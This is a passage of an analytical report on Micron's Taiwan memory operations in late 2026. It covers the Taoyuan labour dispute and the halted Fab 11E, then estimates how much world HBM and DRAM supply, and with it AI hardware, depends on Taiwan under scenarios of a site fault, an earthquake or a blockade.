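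By early December the Taoyuan city government had still not issued the union's registration certificate. The city said it had to determine whether Micron's two Taiwanese companies count as affiliated businesses, and it had written to other government bodies three times, according to *美光工會明起絕食* (王, 2026). The union finds the question absurd because Micron's recruitment page lists both companies as subsidiaries. The law sets no specific deadline for registering a union. The general limit for such applications is two months, which would end around 27 December, but the city can extend it once.

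### Pay and the no-strike clause

On 22 October Micron's Lu Donghui said the company would keep its annual bonus and add a quarterly one linked to profits. EconoTimes reported that about 70 percent of the Taoyuan union's roughly 2,300 members voted against the offer.

The talks then came close to collapse. On 12 November the Taoyuan union published an open letter admitting that its campaign for profit sharing had failed so far, and withdrew from the next meeting. It said it had heard that workers would get the new bonus only if they signed individual agreements giving up their right to dispute their terms. It told members they could sign if the pressure became too great. Micron denies telling anyone to press staff to sign such agreements or to leave the union, and says the bonus does not depend on signing.

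The city government responded by sending the dispute to statutory mediation. A mediated settlement would bind both sides as a collective agreement, according to 黃 (2026), *美光勞資爭議重大進展 張善政多日協調11/17重回談判桌進入調停程序*. At the first session, on 17 November, Micron offered essentially the same terms as in October, and the union put them to a vote. Of the 1,852 members who voted, 1,567 rejected the terms and 282 accepted them, according to 李 (2026), *美光桃園1117調解方案投票「八成反對」 工會籲明提合理方案對等協商*. The rejections made up 84.6 percent of the votes but about 68 percent of the whole membership, so opposition had hardly changed since October.

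Micron argues that the terms are generous. It estimated in its 4 December statement that total pay could rise to nearly 2.7 times its previous level for more than 80 percent of staff. Production workers could earn more than NT$2 million a year, junior engineers up to NT$4 million and more senior engineers up to NT$6 million, or about $190,000. Micron would also raise its pension contributions to 10 percent, increase shift allowances and add three days of leave.

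These are estimates of what workers could earn, and part of the money depends on future profits. The union therefore wants a clear formula for the bonus. By 4 December it had stopped insisting on higher pay and was asking Micron to write the amounts and rules into the agreement, 詹 reported. Micron says it has already given employees individual estimates. A written formula would also let them check their payment in a bad year.

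The harder problem is the no-strike clause, which would bar the union from industrial action while the agreement lasts. Micron has proposed an eight-year term with a possible two-year extension, and presents this as a long-term commitment to Taiwan and its employees. It also has a commercial reason to want the clause, because customers need a steady supply of memory. The union says the clause would leave its members with no way to protect themselves. It wants a shorter term and conditions closer to what labour law requires.

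Micron's DRAM profits can collapse within a year or two, so under an eight-year agreement a bonus tied to them could shrink while the union was unable to strike for something better. But a short agreement would let the union return with new demands at the top of each boom, when a stoppage would cost Micron most.

The third mediation session, on 4 December, ended without agreement. 三立新聞網 reported that the two sides had moved closer on some clauses but still disagreed about the length of the no-strike term and a cooling-off period. Micron said the union left before the session formally ended, and asked the union to reply to the offer by 7 December so that Micron could settle payment of the first quarterly bonus. The next session is due on 18 December.

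The union's chair, Lin Che-jui, and another official announced a hunger strike outside Taoyuan city hall starting on 7 December. They are demanding the certificate for the new union, so a deal on pay would not necessarily end the hunger strike.

### Fab 11E

Fab 11E is the new cleanroom project at Micron's Taoyuan site. Micron planned to spend $4.5 billion on it, with a target date of 2028. The project would add space for advanced DRAM production, and Micron plans to include EUV machines.

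Construction at the Taoyuan plant stopped in mid-October, after the strike vote but before the strike. Tom's Hardware's *Micron's $4.5 billion Taoyuan plant construction halted amidst labor dispute*, citing Bloomberg, reported that little more than minor safety work continued and that Micron had told local officials about the suspension. Some of Bloomberg's sources said executives were worried about the uncertainty of the negotiations. In early November, Han reported that Micron had set no date to resume.

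It is not known whether Micron stopped the work to put pressure on the union. A company has good reason to delay a $4.5 billion project if it can't predict its labour costs or the risk of strikes, but the delay strengthens Micron's bargaining position whatever its motive. The union complained in its letter that warnings about halted construction and investment moving to Singapore had become part of the campaign against it.

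The halt has no direct effect on Taoyuan's current memory output, because Fab 11E had not started production. If the halt lasts, it will reduce what Micron can make from around 2028. Micron said in November that its Taiwanese operations "continue as normal", and again described them as normal on 4 December.

In late November Hsieh Chin-ho, chairman of a Taiwanese financial media company, wrote on Facebook that a senior Micron figure had spoken of suspending further investment in Taiwan, closing the existing Taoyuan plant and laying off its workers. The city government asked Micron about this and found nothing to support it, according to *美光桃園12／4再啟調解看工會方案 市府駁關廠資遣說* (李, 2026). Micron has announced no such decision.

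## What the plants add to AI's dependence on Taiwan at the end of 2026

The AI industry already depended on Taiwan for processors before Micron began stacking HBM there. Micron's plants add memory to that dependence, although most HBM comes from South Korea. The plants matter most in a disruption that affects only Micron and least in a war that also stops TSMC.

### What an AI server needs from Taiwan

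An AI server contains several accelerators, each with its own HBM, along with ordinary processors, DRAM modules, storage and networking. Taiwan's largest contributions are the processors, the advanced packaging that joins them to HBM, and server assembly.

Taiwan had 69 percent of world capacity for processors and other logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2022, according to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2024). Its share of AI processors is probably higher, because Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on TSMC. TSMC also makes some AI processors in Arizona, where it produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in October 2025.

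Packaging was even more concentrated in Taiwan. In 2025 nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging was done there, and Nvidia's wafers from Arizona had to be shipped there to be packaged.

Taiwanese officials often say that the island's companies build about 90 percent of AI servers. That figure includes the many servers that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble in Mexico and the United States, so the share assembled in Taiwan itself is lower. Assembly would also be easier to move than chipmaking.

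### Taiwan's share of HBM

Memory is much less concentrated in Taiwan. The market researcher Counterpoint estimated that SK hynix had 50 percent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, with shares rounded (Kwon, 2026, *마이크론, HBM4 증설 속 대만 신공장 차질…삼성·SK 추격 변수*). SK hynix and Samsung make most of their HBM in South Korea and are expanding there, at Cheongju and Pyeongtaek.

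Counterpoint estimates that Micron has 18 percent of world HBM revenue. Taiwan's direct share of world HBM depends on how much of Micron's HBM needs at least one manufacturing step on the island. If half does, Taiwan's share is about 9 percent, and if all of it does, the share is about 18 percent. The Taiwan shares are calculations from that estimate, not published figures, and they are approximate because a share of revenue can differ from a share of gigabytes.

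The fraction *f* can be much higher than Taiwan's share of the wafers. If Japan made half of the wafers but Taichung stacked all of the chips, every stack would depend on Taiwan, and *f* would be 1. In early December 2026, *f* is probably close to 1, because Micron's packaging plant in Singapore has not started production. The best current estimate of Taiwan's direct share is therefore about 18 percent.

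Singapore will reduce that share only if it receives wafers from outside Taiwan. Suppose it stacks 30 percent of Micron's HBM by the end of 2027, and Taiwan still makes half of the wafers:

- If Singapore uses only Japanese wafers, *f* falls to 0.7 and Taiwan's share of world HBM to about 13 percent.
- If Singapore uses an even mix, *f* is 0.85 and the share is about 15 percent.
- If Singapore uses only Taiwanese wafers, *f* stays at 1 and the share at 18 percent.

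Taiwan may make a larger share of Micron's wafers for HBM4E, the next generation of HBM, than for HBM4, at least at first. Micron (2026) reported in June that HBM4 uses its 1-beta node, while HBM4E will use 1-gamma and enter volume production in 2027. Micron's fabs in Taiwan were already supplying 1-gamma chips when the company installed its first EUV machine in Japan in the summer of 2025, according to AllMind's *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

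The 18 percent leaves out Taiwan's part in South Korean HBM. SK hynix uses base dies from TSMC in its HBM4, and TSMC packages most stacks from both Korean companies with a processor. A stoppage at TSMC would therefore affect Korean HBM too, but that dependence would exist even without Micron's plants.

For ordinary DRAM, Micron reports in its filings that more than half of its DRAM output in fiscal 2025 came from Taiwan. If Micron still has about a fifth of the world DRAM market, as it did in 2024, its Taiwanese plants make more than 10 percent of the world's DRAM.

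### A fault at one site

An accelerator needs a processor, packaging and a full set of HBM stacks, so the scarcest of these limits how many accelerators companies can build. If two run short at once, the larger shortage determines the loss. A 10 percent shortage of processors and a 5 percent shortage of HBM would together cut production by about 10 percent, not 15.

A fault at Micron alone would leave TSMC running but short of memory. If it stopped all stacking in Taichung for a month, the world would lose 18 percent of that month's HBM, or 1.5 percent of a year's supply. Once stocks ran out, accelerator production could fall by up to 18 percent for a month. The fall would probably be smaller, because companies hold some stock and could use the remaining HBM in their most valuable products.

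Nvidia could in principle buy more from Micron's rivals, but they have little memory to spare. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2026 that all three makers' HBM4 had passed Nvidia's quality tests, Kwon reported. But DIGITIMES (2026) reported in October that Samsung was expected to enter 2027 with about 80 percent of its planned memory output already under long-term contract.

A fault in Taoyuan would probably reduce HBM supply less than one in Taichung's packaging buildings. Taichung could keep stacking chips from its own fabs and from Hiroshima, and Micron could move some wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Buyers of ordinary DRAM would then bear more of the loss.

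### An earthquake in central Taiwan

An earthquake could stop production at Micron and TSMC at the same time. TSMC has a large fab in the same Taichung science park as Micron, and packaging plants in Taichung and in Miaoli County, where Tongluo is.

In that case, whichever company recovered more slowly would limit the number of accelerators. Suppose TSMC lost 10 percent of a quarter's processors in an earthquake and Micron's stacking stopped for two weeks. The world would lose about 2.8 percent of its HBM for the quarter. Processors would be scarcer than memory, so Micron's stoppage would not reduce the number of accelerators any further. If TSMC recovered within days and Micron needed a month, the HBM loss would be about 6 percent and memory would be the limit instead.

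Micron's plants could plausibly take longer than TSMC's to recover from an earthquake, which would make the earthquake more disruptive for AI. After the Hualien earthquake of April 2024, TSMC said it had recovered more than 70 percent of its machines within ten hours, while Micron was still short of full DRAM production after eight days. These measures are not directly comparable, because getting a machine working again does not replace the wafers that were inside it.

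### A blockade or war

A blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them, because Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel. The Center for Strategic and International Studies ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade for *Lights Out?* (2025). The study found that energy was Taiwan's greatest weakness and that its natural gas would last only about ten days. Gas supplies more than 40 percent of the island's electricity, so the government would soon have to choose between supplying factories and supplying homes.

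The cost of a war or blockade would extend far beyond AI. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of the world's annual output, and a blockade about half as much. These estimates cover the whole economy and do not separate out the losses from memory chips.

Micron warns investors that political, economic or other actions could affect its operations in Taiwan, and that any loss of output there could seriously harm the company. It says its customers and the wider technology industry would also suffer, because Taiwan is a "central hub" of their supply chain. Its filing for the quarter to 26 February 2026 added international conflicts to the events that could stop goods and materials from moving. Its October 2025 annual report had listed only government actions and civil unrest.

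China can also hurt Micron without using force. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, and Micron warns that further measures could affect its sales or its ability to ship. China is the main producer of some rare earths and other materials that chipmakers need, and has restricted exports of some of them. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings do not show how likely Micron thinks a crisis is.

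There is a good argument that Micron's plants would make little difference to AI in a blockade. TSMC would stop shipping from Taiwan, so few companies could build accelerators even if they had enough memory. South Korea would have far more HBM than the remaining processor plants could use. If supplies of processors and HBM are roughly in balance today, losing Micron's HBM would limit production only if plants outside Taiwan could make and package more than about 82 percent of the world's accelerators, and they can make far less than that.

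That argument holds for HBM but not for ordinary DRAM. In the quarter ending 28 May 2026, the business unit that sells HBM earned $13.8 billion of Micron's $41.5 billion revenue. At least two-thirds therefore came from other products, including flash storage, which Micron makes mainly in Singapore. Phones, PCs, cars and ordinary servers use DRAM, and many of their makers are outside Taiwan. Some could get processors from outside Taiwan but still be unable to finish their products for lack of memory.

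A loss of more than 10 percent of the world's DRAM would be far larger than the loss from the 2024 earthquake, which was about 1 percent of a quarter's output.

South Korean makers could replace some of the missing DRAM. With few accelerators to supply, they could switch wafers from HBM to ordinary memory, which yields more gigabytes per wafer. But the new wafers would take months to finish, and the makers might have to change some equipment, so ordinary DRAM would probably be scarcest in the first months of a blockade. If a war also disrupted shipping around South Korea, buyers could not count on this extra supply.

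### Micron's plants outside Taiwan

Micron is building plants in three other countries that could reduce its dependence on Taiwan. In July 2026 it raised its planned American investment to more than $250 billion through 2035, to support its long-term goal of making 40 percent of its DRAM in the United States (Chen, 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*). It has also begun a ¥1.5 trillion expansion in Hiroshima, mainly for HBM (Hsiao, 2026, *Micron breaks ground on Hiroshima expansion to boost AI memory chip production*). The dates below come mostly from TrendForce's *Inside Micron’s $1 Trillion Market Cap Leap* (2026), and the New York budget comes from *Fab Tracker Q226* (2026).

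| Site | Work | Planned spending | First output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | HBM packaging | $7 billion | Early 2027 |
| Idaho, first fab | DRAM wafers | Part of the American plan | Mid-2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM wafers | $1.8 billion for the site, plus equipment | Second half of 2027 |
| Hiroshima, Japan | Advanced DRAM, mainly for HBM | ¥1.5 trillion ($9.3 billion) | About 2028 |
| Idaho, second fab | DRAM wafers | Part of the American plan | Late 2028 |
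| Fab 11E, Taoyuan | Advanced DRAM | Up to $4.5 billion | Target was 2028, but construction has stopped |
| New York | DRAM wafers | $100 billion for the whole complex | 2030 |

Micron's packaging plant in Singapore should be the first to make a difference to HBM. It appears to be on schedule, since Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) already gave 2027 as the year it would start to add supply. A second packaging site would also protect Micron against a fault in Taichung, even if many of the wafers still came from Taiwan. It would not replace Taichung immediately, because a new plant needs time to increase output and get customers to approve its products.

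Micron's first Idaho fab is due to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, but the company plans to bring HBM packaging to the United States only after it completes the second Idaho fab. Until then, any HBM chips made in Idaho would have to go to Asia for stacking, and if they went to Taichung, they would still depend on Taiwan.

Micron is also moving some older production out of Taiwan. TrendForce (2026) reported in May that Micron would gradually reduce 1-alpha production there and move much of the equipment to its fab in Manassas, Virginia. The Virginia fab will make DDR4 and LPDDR4, older types of memory used in products such as cars and industrial machines. This will make the supply of those chips less dependent on Taiwan, but also free cleanroom space there, which Micron will probably use for newer DRAM. The move could therefore increase Micron's production in Taiwan of the memory that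 AI needs.

Micron could also meet the 40 percent goal while making more DRAM in Taiwan. Suppose it makes 100 units of DRAM today, 60 of them in Taiwan, and later doubles its total to 200. Under the goal, the United States would make 80 units, leaving 120 for other countries. If Taiwan made 80 of those, its share would fall from 60 to 40 percent, though its output would rise by a third. The world would depend on Taiwan for a smaller share of Micron's memory, but a stoppage there would remove more chips than it would today.

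### A market with little to spare

Demand is growing so quickly that Micron needs the new plants as well as the old ones. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said on 18 November that it had already sold 75 percent of its 2027 output and was discussing 2028 with customers. *마이크론 CEO "2027년 물량 75% 판매"…엔비디아와 협력 지속* (Kwon, 2026) reported that he expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Wallstreetcn's *美光电话会* (2026) reported that most of Micron's HBM for 2027 is also under contract.

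Micron has signed 26 long-term agreements with customers, many for five years, backed by $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments. Customers must pay for the agreed quantity whether or not they take it. The agreements protect Micron if demand falls and give customers a claim on future output, but they do not give customers a second source if production in Taichung stops.

Micron's spending plans have grown with demand. In March 2026 it expected to spend more than $25 billion in fiscal 2026 and at least $10 billion more the following year, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). By the autumn it planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half, which should bring the year's total above $50 billion. Most of the increase will go into new buildings, which take years to complete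 and equip. Micron executives have warned that significant new memory supply may not arrive until 2028, according to Liang's *Micron: AI memory crunch rewrites the market with long-term deals and custom designs* (2026).

The shortage makes each stoppage more expensive, because neither Micron nor its rivals have idle lines that could make up the loss. It also discourages Micron from closing working fabs in Taiwan just to spread the risk. If the AI boom ended, plants elsewhere would have more spare capacity, but Micron would have less money and less reason to finish the plants meant to reduce its dependence on Taiwan.
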